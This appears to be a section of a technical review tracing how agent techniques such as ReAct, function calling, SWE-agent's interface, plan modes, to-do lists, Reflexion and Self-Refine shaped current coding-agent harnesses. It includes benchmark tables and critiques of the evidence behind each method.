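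The "think" tool also has a clear origin, the benchmark tau-bench. Tau-bench includes the tool in its standard environment, and Anthropic took its sample definition from there. The online write-up *ThinkTool (Think)* reproduces the code of a similar tool for working in software repositories, and the code's description also credits tau-bench.

The evidence for o1 is much weaker. Lightman and colleagues cited Wei, Kojima and Zelikman in May 2023, so researchers at OpenAI knew all three papers more than a year before o1 appeared. Lightman's team also fine-tuned their solution-writing model on its own correct solutions, as Zelikman and colleagues had done, but said this was only to get the format right. OpenAI has said it trained o1 with reinforcement learning, but it has not published the tasks or the reward.

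It is reasonable to guess that OpenAI trained o1 by rewarding correct answers to problems whose answers can be checked, since DeepSeek got similar behaviour that way, but OpenAI may also have graded individual steps or started from reasoning written by people. The model's output is little help in working out which methods OpenAI used, because the company hides o1's full reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, takes this to mean that OpenAI doesn't want competitors to train their own models on the reasoning.

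## The loop of reasoning, acting and observing

Chain-of-thought gets a model to reason in steps, but those steps can use only what the model has learned or what is in the prompt. ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", alternates this written reasoning with actions, so each step can use the result of the latest action. Shunyu Yao of Princeton University developed it during an internship at Google with colleagues from both institutions, and they published it in October 2022.

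### Thought, action and observation

Yao and colleagues start from an agent that picks each action on the basis of everything that has happened so far. At step t this context is

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

where each o is an observation and each a is an action. The agent picks its next action with probability π(aₜ | cₜ). An ordinary agent picks from a fixed set of actions A, such as searches. ReAct enlarges the set to

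 = A ∪ L

where L contains every possible piece of text. A choice from L is a thought. It changes nothing in the outside world and brings back no observation, but it becomes part of the context, so later actions can depend on it. Anthropic's "think" tool of 2025 fits this definition closely.

For questions about Wikipedia, the model had three actions. `Search` returned the first five sentences of a page, `lookup` found the next sentence containing a given phrase, and `finish` gave the answer. Yao and colleagues kept the search tool weak on purpose, so that the model had to reason about what to look for. They wrote out six solved HotpotQA questions by hand and put them in the prompt. One asks for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny (an episode of mountain building) extends into:

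| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Search for the orogeny, find the area its eastern sector reaches, then find that area's elevation | `Search[Colorado orogeny]` | It was an episode of mountain building in and around Colorado |
| 2 | This says nothing about the eastern sector, so look that up | `Lookup[eastern sector]` | The eastern sector extends into the High Plains |
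| 3 | Find the elevation of the High Plains | `Search[High Plains]` | The name refers to two different regions |
| 4 | The American region is the right one | `Search[High Plains (United States)]` | The land rises from about 1,800 to 7,000 feet |
| 5 | That is the answer | `Finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft]` | |

Given a new question, the model continues the pattern, writing a thought and an action each time the program calls it.

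To compare ReAct with simpler methods, Yao and colleagues deleted parts of the same examples. They removed the thoughts to test acting alone, which left the same searches with no explanation of why one led to the next. They removed the actions and observations to test reasoning alone. This reduced the Colorado example to two sentences, which state that the eastern sector reaches the High Plains and that the High Plains rise from 1,800 to 7,000 feet. A model following that example has to recall such facts from training.

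### Where ReAct helped

The table shows results for the largest version of PaLM on HotpotQA and on FEVER, a set of claims that the model has to check against Wikipedia.

| Prompt | HotpotQA | FEVER |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions and answers only | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| Reasoning alone (chain-of-thought) | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Acting alone | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| Reasoning alone, majority of 21 attempts | 33.4% | 60.4% |
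| ReAct first, then the majority of reasoning attempts | 35.1% | 62.0% |
| Majority of reasoning attempts first, then ReAct | 34.2% | 64.6% |

On HotpotQA, ReAct scored below chain-of-thought and slightly below a prompt with no reasoning. Yao and colleagues think the fixed format left the model less freedom to reason, and they often saw it get stuck repeating an earlier thought and action. Combining ReAct with chain-of-thought gave the best results. In one version, the model switched to reasoning from memory if ReAct found no answer within a set number of steps. All of these scores were far below those of systems trained for the tasks, which reached 67.5% and 89.5%.

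ReAct did better on tasks that needed many actions. In ALFWorld, the household text game, the agent has to complete jobs such as putting a clean pan on a table. The model could choose when to write a thought instead of writing one before every action. ReAct completed 71% of 134 games, compared with 45% for acting alone and 37% for BUTLER, an agent that had learned from about 100,000 expert runs for each type of task.

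The 71% came from the best of six prompts, and the average was 57%. However, the figure for acting alone is also a best of six, and even ReAct's worst prompt scored 48%. Without thoughts, the model often failed to break the goal into parts or lost track of where things were. When Yao and colleagues restricted the thoughts to the goal and the current subgoal, the best score fell to 53%.

ReAct gave a smaller gain on WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products. The agent had to buy an item that matched a written request, and it succeeded 40.0% of the time with ReAct and 30.1% with acting alone. Human experts succeeded 59.6% of the time.

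### Thoughts or similar examples

The main criticism of ReAct is that its success came from the examples in the prompt. In ALFWorld, Yao and colleagues always gave the model two solved games of the same type as the one it had to play. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, by Mudit Verma, Siddhant Bhambri and Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, tests the effect of changing those examples. The table shows the share of games each model completed.

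| Model | Original ReAct | All thoughts moved to the start | Thoughts replaced by a stock phrase | Both examples from another task type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6% | 46.6% | 30.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.7% | 61.9% | 41.0% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4 | 23.3% | 43.3% | 36.6% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6% | 50.0% | 30.0% | 6.6% |

The last column is the strongest evidence. All six task types use the same household and many of the same actions, yet performance fell sharply when neither example matched the task. Even when the examples showed how to place one object and the task was to place two, GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9%. If the models had learned from the examples how to reason about a household, their performance should have fallen much less.

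The evidence against the thoughts themselves is weaker. The three OpenAI models did better when all the reasoning came first, but Claude 3 Opus, the best of the four with the original prompt, did slightly worse. It won only four fewer games out of 60, the number Verma and colleagues ran for both Opus and GPT-4. Opus lost almost half its successes when a stock phrase replaced the thoughts, so their content seems to have mattered to that model.

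The original experiment partly answers this objection. Yao and colleagues built the acting-only prompts from the same solved games, so the examples were just as similar to the task in both conditions. Similarity can explain why a prompt worked at all, but not the gap between 71% and 45%. However, when Verma and colleagues also tried examples with two failed actions and no advice on what to do next, GPT-4 rose to 50.0% and Opus fell only to 53.3%. The written thoughts may have helped PaLM in 2022 more than the newer models.

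GPT-3.5 Turbo depended just as much on similar examples when all the thoughts came at the start. Its score fell from 46.6% to 10.4% when both examples came from another task type. Every prompt in the study kept the loop, so the criticism does not apply to the loop itself.

### LangChain and AutoGPT

The LangChain framework brought ReAct to many developers through a ready-made "zero-shot ReAct" agent. This agent's prompt replaced ReAct's solved examples with a list of tools and an instruction to write a labelled thought, action and action input. LangChain's code then searched the model's reply for these labels. On the scale of influence used for products, ReAct is an acknowledged source because LangChain used its name.

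AutoGPT, which the developer Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023, applied a similar loop to open-ended goals, such as researching a market or building a business. At each step, GPT-4 returned its thoughts, a plan, self-criticism and a command, and the program ran the command and called the model again. AutoGPT attracted a lot of attention, but it soon became known for repeating itself, losing track of the goal and running up charges without finishing.

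Experiments with similar loops suggest several reasons. Repetition was already a common error in the original ReAct tests. Models also often failed to turn a thought into a valid action. In the Arizona State experiments, 40% of the actions GPT-3.5 Instruct took after a thought were invalid, as were 80% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

Mistakes also accumulate over a long run. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) found in *SWE-agent* that a coding agent had a 90.5% chance of eventually making a successful edit, but only a 57.2% chance after one failed attempt. They ruled out Meta's Llama 3 partly because its context window of 8,000 tokens was too small for a long exchange. The standard GPT-4 of early 2023 had a window of about the same size. AutoGPT's goals also had no equivalent of a failing test, so it often had no reliable way to measure its progress.

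The basic loop was probably not AutoGPT's main problem, because products with much better models now use a similar one. But those products also have better tools and ways to shorten the history, and AutoGPT's failure does not show how much each of these mattered.

### Function calling

Early agents depended on the model writing its actions in exactly the right form. If it left out a bracket or added a comment, the program might not find the action. This was an obstacle for weaker models. Claude 3 Haiku did not produce a single correctly formatted action in the Arizona State tests, even after the researchers added more specific instructions.

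OpenAI introduced function calling in June 2023 to make this more reliable. The model returned the name of the function to call and its arguments in JSON, a standard format that programs can read directly. OpenAI had trained the models to do this, so developers no longer had to teach the format with examples. The model could still choose the wrong function or supply a wrong argument.

Function calling replaced ReAct's written action but did not require a thought. A model could return the name of a function with no reasoning before it, and an agent that worked this way was closer to the acting-alone condition than to ReAct. Rombaut points to a separate line of research behind function calling, from 2023 and 2024, on training models to use tools. ReAct may have increased the demand for tool calls, but the structured format could well have come from that research or from OpenAI's experience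 with plugins.

### SWE-agent and its interface

SWE-agent, which a team at Princeton released in 2024, was still a text-based ReAct agent. At each step it prompted the model for a thought and a command, and prompted it again if the reply was malformed. This format came directly from ReAct, which the SWE-agent paper cites as its source, and Shunyu Yao worked on both.

The new idea was to design the agent's tools as carefully as a software company designs an interface for people. Yang and colleagues called this the agent-computer interface, meaning the commands available to the agent and the form in which the computer reports back. A Linux shell, for instance, has commands with dozens of options and may say nothing after an edit. SWE-agent added a smaller set of commands:

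- A file viewer showed up to 100 lines at a time, with line numbers.
- One command replaced a range of lines and displayed the result.
- A syntax checker rejected edits that introduced certain errors and told the model why.
- Searches returned a short list, or a request to be more specific if there were over 50 matches.

SWE-agent also reduced all but the last five observations to a single line each, to save space in the context window.

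With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent resolved 12.47% of the 2,294 issues in SWE-bench. The previous best was 3.8%, from a system that retrieved relevant files and had the model write a patch in one call. On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 issues, the same model solved 8 issues with the one-call system, 33 as an agent with an ordinary shell, and 54 with SWE-agent. Letting the model act and see the results appears to have helped at least as much as SWE-agent's better interface did, though it cost about ten times as much per solved issue as the one-call system.

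Yang and colleagues state in their introduction that the interface added 10.7 percentage points over the shell. That figure matches the gap between SWE-agent, which solved 18.0% of tasks with a worked demonstration in its prompt, and a shell agent that solved 7.3% without one. With a demonstration, the shell agent solved 11.0%, so a fairer estimate of the interface's contribution is 7 points.

They also changed parts of the interface one at a time:

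| Version of SWE-agent | Issues solved in SWE-bench Lite |
| --- | --- |
| Full version | 18.0% |
| No demonstration in the prompt | 16.3% |
| No special search commands | 15.7% |
| No syntax check | 15.0% |
| 30 lines of a file at a time | 14.3% |
| Whole file at once | 12.7% |
| Search results shown one by one | 12.0% |
| No special edit command | 10.3% |

A badly designed tool could be worse than none. When search results appeared one at a time, as they do in many programs for people, the agent tended to go through every match and use up its budget. Without the demonstration, SWE-agent solved only five fewer issues, so it depended much less on examples than the ALFWorld agents did. None of these tests removed ReAct's thought step, so they do not measure how much it contributed.

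### "Building effective agents"

*Building effective agents*, a guide Anthropic published in December 2024, also uses the term "agent-computer interface" and recommends putting as much effort into these interfaces as designers put into interfaces for people. Anthropic's engineers wrote that they had spent more time on the tools for their own SWE-bench agent than on its overall prompt. When the model kept making mistakes with relative file paths after changing folders, they made the tool accept only full paths. Like SWE-agent's syntax checker, this change prevents an error that a prompt would only have warned against.

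Yang and colleagues present the agent-computer interface as their own concept, and the phrase is unusual enough that Anthropic probably took it from their work, directly or through other developers. The shared phrase is stronger evidence of borrowing than a common word like "plan", but it does not show that Anthropic used any of SWE-agent's commands in Claude Code.

The guide also advises developers to start with direct calls to a model and add complexity only when it improves results. It warns that frameworks can hide the underlying prompts and replies, which makes errors harder to find. For tasks with predictable stages, it suggests fixed workflows, such as a chain of prompts. Liu and colleagues find that Claude Code fits this advice because it runs a simple main loop and uses one of the guide's workflow patterns to hand tasks to subagents.

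### The loop in current harnesses

In simplified form, the loop in a current coding agent looks like this:

```
messages = instructions + project notes + user's request

repeat until the turn limit:
    if messages are too long:
        shorten them
    reply = call model with messages and tool descriptions
    add reply to messages
    if reply contains no tool call:
        show reply to user and stop
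    for each tool call in reply:
        if the call is permitted:
            result = run the tool
        else:
            result = "not permitted"
        add result to messages
```

This code contains no instruction for the model to think or plan. It also differs from the original ReAct loop in allowing several tool calls per reply. Liu and colleagues found that Claude Code can run tool calls at the same time if they only read files, but runs those that change something one after another. The same function runs the agent in the terminal, in code editors and in programs built with the Agent SDK. Liu and colleagues interpret this loop as ReAct and note as a drawback that the agent commits to each action without first comparing alternative paths.

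Rombaut sorted the 13 open-source scaffolds in his study by their main control structure:

| Main control structure | Number | Scaffolds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sequential ReAct loop | 7 | Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, OpenCode, Cline, OpenHands, SWE-agent, mini-swe-agent |
| Separate phases with different tools | 2 | AutoCodeRover, Prometheus |
| Tree search | 2 | DARS-Agent, Moatless Tools |
| Fixed sequence of steps | 1 | Agentless |
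| Loop directed by the user | 1 | Aider |

At least three scaffolds besides these seven also use ReAct, but as part of a larger structure. Prometheus, for example, runs a ReAct loop inside individual stages. In all, 11 of the 13 scaffolds combine more than one type of loop. The sample is not random, and the same team built SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent, a deliberately minimal version, so these are not 13 independent decisions to adopt ReAct.

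The label is also used whether or not the model has to reason before acting. SWE-agent required a thought before every command, but a loop like the one above runs the same way with or without one. A reader of the source code for such a loop can confirm that the model acts and sees results, but not that it reasons in between.

### ReAct without the format

The cycle of acting and reading the results is the part of ReAct that is easiest to find in current products, but it was also the least new. OpenAI's WebGPT already worked this way in 2021. Yao and colleagues also acknowledge that they built on Inner Monologue, a robot-planning system from earlier in 2022 that fed observations back to a language model. They saw their contribution as the free-form reasoning between actions.

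That reasoning now comes mostly from training. Claude Code sends the model a thinking setting with each call instead of the solved examples used in a ReAct prompt. The original ReAct paper gives some reason to expect reasoning to remain useful after training. In its fine-tuning experiment, modelled on STaR, models trained on thoughts and actions did better than those trained on actions alone. But this was one experiment on question answering, and it doesn't show that a modern reasoning model needs a separate thought before each action.

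Some evidence also suggests that an agent's actions should match its reasoning. Rombaut cites Bouzenia and Pradel's study of three agents, which found a mismatch between the thought and the action in only 0.5% to 4.8% of steps. Runs with mismatches were much more likely to fail. The mismatches may have caused the failures, or hard tasks may have caused both.

Yao and colleagues claimed that a person could correct a ReAct agent by reading and editing its thoughts, which were ordinary text in the prompt. After the agent failed one ALFWorld game, a researcher removed a false statement from one thought and added hints to another, and the agent then completed the task. Users of current products can still interrupt an agent and give it new instructions, but they can't find and correct a mistaken thought where a company hides the model's full reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1.

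## Written plans and to-do lists

The first thought in the ReAct paper's Colorado example was a short plan, but ReAct did not require the model to plan a whole task in advance. Between May 2022 and May 2023, several research groups and one venture capitalist published methods that made planning a separate step. Coding products now also use plans, though partly for other purposes.

### Breaking a problem into parts

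Chain-of-thought prompts often failed when a problem was harder than the examples in the prompt. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues at Google, 2022) addressed this with two stages. The model first breaks the problem into easier subproblems, following examples of how to do so. The program then has the model solve them one at a time, adding each answer to the prompt before asking the next question. In one example, Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more than Elsa, and the question is how many they have together. The first subproblem is how many Anna has (7), and the second is the total (12).

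One test was to join the last letters of the words in a list, so that "think, machine, learning" gives "keg". The worked examples in the prompt used lists of only two and three words. The table shows how OpenAI's code-davinci-002 did on longer lists.

| Words in the list | Answers only | Chain-of-thought | Least-to-most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0% | 84.2% | 94.0% |
| 8 | 0% | 50.2% | 83.0% |
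| 12 | 0% | 31.8% | 74.0% |

The gap was even larger on SCAN, a benchmark in which the model translates commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions. On the version that tests unusually long sequences, least-to-most prompting scored 99.7% and chain-of-thought 16.2%. Both prompts had the same 14 translation examples, but least-to-most had 8 more that showed how to split a command. These tasks suited the method because they can be divided more neatly than a software project. SCAN's commands follow a small, regular grammar, and Zhou and colleagues chose examples intended to cover all of it.

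*Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used no examples in the prompt. It replaced Kojima and colleagues' "Let's think step by step" with "Let's first understand the problem and devise a plan to solve the problem", followed by an instruction to carry out the plan. A longer version, PS+, adds instructions to list the relevant variables, work out intermediate results and pay attention to the arithmetic. The table gives results for OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

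| Prompt | GSM8K | Average of six sets of mathematics problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Let's think step by step" | 56.4% | 70.4% |
| Plan-and-Solve | 58.2% | 72.9% |
| PS+ | 59.3% | 76.7% |

Asking for a plan added 2.5 points on average, and the extra instructions in PS+ added another 3.8. The gain was modest partly because plans were meant to prevent missing steps, which were not the most common error. Wang and colleagues examined 100 answers to the older prompt and found misunderstandings of the problem in 27, missing steps in 12 and calculation errors in 7. A majority vote among ten answers helped much more than planning. On GSM8K, it raised PS+ from 58.7% to 73.7%, and the older prompt reached 70.7% with the same vote.

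### Planning every tool call in advance

Neither method used tools. In *ReWOO*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) applied planning to agents that use tools, mainly to save money. A ReAct agent resends its instructions, examples and history with every call to the model, and they noted that a single AutoGPT task could easily cost more than a dollar. ReWOO, short for "reasoning without observation", has the model plan all its tool calls before it sees any results.

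One of their test questions asks whether the Speaker of the House is older this year than last year, given the text of the 2023 State of the Union address. ReWOO would handle it in three stages:

1. The Planner, a single call to the model, writes all the steps. Each step names a tool and reserves a label for its result. A plan for this question could look like this:

```
#E1 = SearchSOTU[Speaker of the House]
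#E2 = Google[Speaker of the House in 2022]
#E3 = LLM[Which Speaker is older, the one in #E1 or in #E2?]
```

2. The Worker runs the tools in order and replaces each label with the result, so the third step receives the text found by the first two.
3. The Solver, another call to the model, receives the question, the plan and the results, and writes the answer.

The saving grows with the number of steps, k. Let C be the length of the instructions, S the examples, Q the question and s the text that each step adds. The total input is then roughly:

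ReAct: k(C + S + Q) + ½k(k − 1)s

ReWOO: 2C + S + 2Q + ks

On a five-step task, ReAct sends the examples five times and the equivalent of ten steps of history, while ReWOO sends the examples once and five steps of history. On HotpotQA with GPT-3.5, ReWOO used about 2,000 tokens per question, compared with about 9,800 for ReAct.

On HotpotQA, ReWOO's accuracy was 42.4% and ReAct's was 40.8%. Xu and colleagues report an average gain of 4.4 points over six public benchmarks, but the scores in their table give an average of about 2.6. The tools often did not help. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the model scored 80.6% without tools, 66.6% with ReWOO and 59.4% with ReAct. ReWOO's clearest benefit was therefore its lower cost. Current harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex reduce costs in another way, by caching the parts of the prompt that stay the same between calls.

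A fixed plan works badly when the agent can't know what it will find. Xu and colleagues give the example of an ALFWorld game in which the agent has to put a vase in a safe. The room has 21 drawers, shelves and cabinets where the vase could be, so the Planner would have to list them all. Fixing a failing test is similar, because the agent often can't tell which file to change until it has read the error message.

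### BabyAGI's task list

BabyAGI kept a plan but revised it after every result. Yohei Nakajima, a partner at the venture capital firm Untapped Capital, released it in March 2023 as a short program rather than a research paper. Fortune (2023) covered it alongside AutoGPT. Stryker's *What is BabyAGI?* describes a loop in which the program takes a task from a list, has an OpenAI model carry it out, and saves the result in a database it can search during later tasks. The model then adds new tasks based on the result and reprioritizes the list. The loop ends when the list is empty or the program reaches a stopping condition.

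The original *BabyAGI* kept a task list that the model updated as it worked, which is closer to the to-do lists in current products than ReWOO's fixed plan is. According to its PyPI page, the program "introduced task planning as a method for developing autonomous agents". That is generous, since AutoGPT also asked GPT-4 for a plan, and classical planning software had been computing sequences of actions for decades. Nakajima has since archived the original, and the page warns against using its experimental successor in production.

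### Plan modes

A plan mode is a setting in which a coding agent can read a project but not change it. If a user asked the agent to fix the tests in auth.ts, it would read the file and its tests and propose an edit, and the user would decide whether to allow the edit. Barbaste and colleagues found a read-only planning mode in all four company harnesses they studied: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe.

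The harnesses enforce the restriction in different ways. In plan mode, Gemini CLI's harness still gives the model its full list of tools but lets it use only those that read or search. The user must approve the plan before the agent can leave this mode. OpenDev, an open-source agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026), leaves tools that make changes off the list it gives the model. Codex's Plan setting can also change the model, its instructions and how much it reasons.

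These controls limit what the agent can do before the user approves the plan, but they don't make it follow the plan afterwards. Bui counts the restriction as part of the second of OpenDev's five safety layers, and Barbaste and colleagues also discuss plan modes mainly under safety and permissions. In the experiments with least-to-most prompting, Plan-and-Solve and ReWOO, the plan was meant to produce a better or cheaper answer, and no person approved it before the model or program carried it out. A plan mode may improve the result too, but it also gives the user a chance to catch a misunderstanding before the agent edits anything.

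Asking users to approve a plan works only if they read it. Liu and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and say that people stop reviewing such prompts once they get used to them. One plan is easier to review than dozens of separate requests, but users may come to approve plans automatically too.

### Keeping the goal in view

A to-do tool lets the model write down the steps of a task and mark each one when it is done. In 2025, Claude Code had a to-do tool called TodoWrite, and Codex CLI had one called update_plan. LangChain's harness, Deep Agents, also includes one. A to-do tool adds the current list to the model's context but, like Anthropic's "think" tool, does none of the work itself. The harness can also show the list to the user.

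The list is most useful on long tasks, where details of the original request can disappear when a harness replaces old messages with a summary. A list that the model has just updated is among the newest messages, which harnesses often keep word for word. Liu and colleagues regard the context window as the main constraint on Claude Code's design, and they found five separate methods that run before each model call to reduce the context.

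Some harnesses protect the goal without relying on a to-do list:

- Mistral Vibe puts the user's earlier messages back into the context next to the summary.
- OpenCode requires each summary to have sections for the objective, the state of the work and the next move, which makes the summary a kind of plan.
- OpenDev inserts reminders during long sessions, because its model tends to lose track of instructions given at the start.

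A list kept only in the context is lost when a new session starts without the old history. To keep a plan for longer, a user can have the agent save it as a file in the repository, where the next session can read it and a colleague can correct it. Harnesses already use files as memory. OpenHands, for example, instructs its model to record lasting facts in AGENTS.md, a file of project notes. But a saved plan can become outdated, and an agent that follows it may repeat finished work or act on a decision the team has since reversed.

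### A plan the model can ignore

Liu and colleagues observe that Claude Code does not impose "explicit planning graphs" on the model's reasoning. A planning graph specifies in code which steps are permitted and which can follow which. They contrast Claude Code with LangGraph, where developers define such a graph, and with the coding agent Devin, which maintains explicit structures for planning and tracking tasks. In their interpretation, Anthropic expects better models to benefit more from good tools and context management than from a framework that limits their choices.

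This is compatible with a plan mode and a to-do list. ReWOO's program reads the plan and runs each step in order, whereas Claude Code's plan is text in the context, and the model still chooses every action. If a test fails for an unexpected reason, the model can drop the rest of the plan and write another. Barbaste and colleagues call the plan modes of the four company harnesses "plan-execute grafted onto ReAct". The combination avoids ReWOO's difficulty with the vase, but the model can also abandon a good plan.

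### OpenAI's measurement

Unlike most product documents, OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* (April 2025) quantifies the effect of planning. It suggests an optional instruction for coding agents that begins "You MUST plan extensively before each function call" and also tells the model to reflect on the results of earlier calls. OpenAI reports that prompting for explicit planning raised GPT-4.1's pass rate by 4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues checked by human reviewers.

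The guide does not specify whether this means 4 percentage points (20 more issues solved) or a relative increase of 4%. At GPT-4.1's best score of 55%, a relative increase would be about 2 points. The planning instruction and two others, to keep going until the problem is solved and to read files instead of guessing, together raised the score by "close to 20%". If the effects simply add up, the other two account for most of the gain. The choice of model also mattered more than planning. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reports that GPT-4.1 scored 21.4 points higher than GPT-4o on the same benchmark.

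The result is also weak evidence for planning a whole task in advance, because the instruction to plan before each call and reflect on the last result is closer to ReAct's thoughts than to Plan-and-Solve. GPT-4.1 was not a reasoning model, so some of the benefit may have come from making it write any reasoning at all between actions.

OpenAI's later guide to GPT-5.5 describes the model as better suited to complex coding tasks that require planning. It advises developers to state explicitly the test expectations, the acceptance criteria and when the agent should continue or ask for help. This is consistent with absorption, since the developer defines the goal and the model works out the steps, but the evidence is OpenAI's description of its own model rather than a measurement.

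### Papers or ordinary practice

In its documentation, LangChain credited BabyAGI and the Plan-and-Solve paper as the main inspirations for its 2023 "plan-and-execute" agent. Both count as acknowledged sources for an agent framework. The credit doesn't show that they influenced the company harnesses, which don't run on LangChain's code.

The evidence for those harnesses is much weaker. OpenAI attributes the advice in its GPT-4.1 guide to "extensive internal testing". Bui credits ReAct for OpenDev's loop but presents Plan Mode as a safety measure. Barbaste and colleagues cite Plan-and-Solve in their survey of research as a simple precursor of tree search, but the citation is theirs, not the companies'. Plan modes could also have spread between products. Codex adopted its mode selector after Gemini CLI had one.

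Ordinary work habits explain these features at least as well. People wrote to-do lists and asked for approval before starting work long before language models existed, and some of the published methods also draw on human practice. Zhou and colleagues took the name "least-to-most prompting" from educational psychology, where it means helping students learn a skill through a series of prompts. Nakajima told Fast Company Middle East that he built BabyAGI by copying his own routine of starting with the first item on his list each morning, adding tasks during the day and reordering them at night. A product team could have copied the same routine without knowing about BabyAGI.

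## Reflection and self-correction

Planning methods apply before an agent acts, while reflection methods apply after an attempt has gone wrong. The best-known reflection method is Reflexion, which Noah Shinn of Northeastern University and colleagues published in March 2023. Shunyu Yao, who developed ReAct, was a co-author.

### How Reflexion works

*Reflexion* divides the work into three roles, each of which a language model can fill. The actor attempts the task, for example with a ReAct loop. The evaluator scores the attempt. If the attempt failed, a self-reflection model reads the trajectory and the score and writes a note on what went wrong and what to do instead. The program puts this note in the actor's prompt for the next attempt:

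```
memory = empty
repeat until success or the trial limit:
    trajectory = actor(task, memory)
    score = evaluator(trajectory)
    if score means failure:
        note = reflect(trajectory, score, memory)
        memory = the last few notes, including this one
```

The memory usually held one to three notes because the models of the time had small context windows. The model's weights never changed, so anything the agent learned was in the notes.

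Suppose an agent using Reflexion has to fix the three failing tests in auth.ts, and its first edit fixes only two. The evaluator runs the tests and reports that expired sessions still count as valid. The self-reflection model might then write: "I compared a time in seconds with a clock in milliseconds. Convert them to the same unit first." On the second attempt, the actor receives this note along with its earlier code and the test results. An ordinary agent loop would also return the failed test to the model, but Reflexion adds a separate model call to explain the failure and keeps the explanation for later attempts.

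Some notes are useful mainly because they record facts. In one ALFWorld game, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It found the mug, went to the wrong desk and failed. It then noted that the lamp was on desk 1, and on the second attempt it went straight there. The note helped only because the program reset the same room, with the lamp in the same place.

### Where the signal of failure came from

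A retry helps only if something can tell the agent that it has failed. Shinn and colleagues used a different signal for each type of task:

| Task | Without Reflexion | With Reflexion | Signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval (short Python functions) | 80.1% | 91.0% | Tests written by the model |
| MBPP (basic Python problems) | 80.1% | 77.1% | Tests written by the model |
| ALFWorld | About 75% | 97% (130 of 134 games) | The game's report of success and a hand-written rule for spotting failure |
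| HotpotQA, searching Wikipedia | 39% | 51% | Comparison with the correct answer |
| HotpotQA, relevant passages supplied | 68% | 80% | Comparison with the correct answer |

The HotpotQA results depended most on outside feedback. After each attempt, the program compared the agent's answer with the answer key and returned only whether it was correct. A user asking a new question has no answer key to provide this feedback.

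The ALFWorld game reported when a task was complete. The researchers' rule ended an attempt if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. The ReAct agent without reflection also got fresh attempts, but it stopped improving after six or seven, while Reflexion continued to solve more games over 12 attempts. This is better evidence that the notes helped than a comparison with a single attempt would be.

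The programming results relied least on outside information. The model wrote up to six tests for each function and a computer ran them, so the feedback was only as reliable as the tests. Of the solutions that passed these tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP. Shinn and colleagues give this difference as the reason Reflexion lowered the MBPP score.

The Reflexion paper also reports results with parts of the method removed, on 50 hard HumanEval problems translated into Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% in one attempt and 68% with full Reflexion. With reflection but no tests, it solved 52%, because it could not recognise a correct solution and kept making harmful edits. With tests but no written reflection, it solved 60%, the same as in one attempt. This suggests that both parts matter, but the full method solved only four more problems than a single attempt.

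Reflexion also failed on WebShop, the simulated online shop. Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials because the agent was not improving and its notes were not useful.

### Self-Refine

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), published in the same month, describes a simpler method. One model writes a draft, then criticises and revises it up to four times. The method needs no test or answer key. In one example, the model writes a loop to add the numbers from 1 to n, criticises it as slow, and replaces it with the formula n(n + 1)/2.

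Self-Refine improved results by about 20 percentage points on average over seven tasks. With GPT-4, the preference score for dialogue responses rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, and the share of programs it sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. But GPT-4's score on mathematics problems rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions to these problems was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain in mathematics was at least 5%.

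Self-Refine worked best on tasks where a draft could be improved without first finding a hidden mistake, because it is easier to see that a reply is unhelpful than that one line of a plausible calculation is wrong.

### Can a model correct its own reasoning?

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that the reported gains in reasoning from self-correction depended on the answer key. They asked models to answer a question, review the answer and answer again. In one condition, the program used the answer key to stop as soon as an answer was correct. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer.

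| Model and task | First answer | With the answer key | Without it, after two reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |

With the answer key, the model revised only wrong answers, so its score could not fall. Even guessing would have raised the score on CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question. A model that picked at random among the options it had not tried would correct half its mistakes in two further attempts and score about 88%. GPT-3.5 scored only slightly higher with the answer key, at 89.7%, so the gain is weak evidence that the model was learning from its reviews.

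Huang and colleagues also criticised one of Self-Refine's largest gains. The task was to write text that included a long list of concepts, but the first prompt did not clearly tell the model to use all of them. Self-Refine raised ChatGPT's coverage of the concepts from 44% to 67%. When they stated the requirement in the first prompt, a newer version of the model scored 81.8% on its first draft, and Self-Refine lowered this to 75.1%.

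"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" makes a narrower objection than its title suggests, because it accepts that feedback from unit tests, search engines and other tools can help a model fix its mistakes. Its GPT-4 results come from small samples, 200 questions on GSM8K and 100 on HotpotQA. But scores fell for all four models tested, and other wordings of the review prompt did not produce a gain either.

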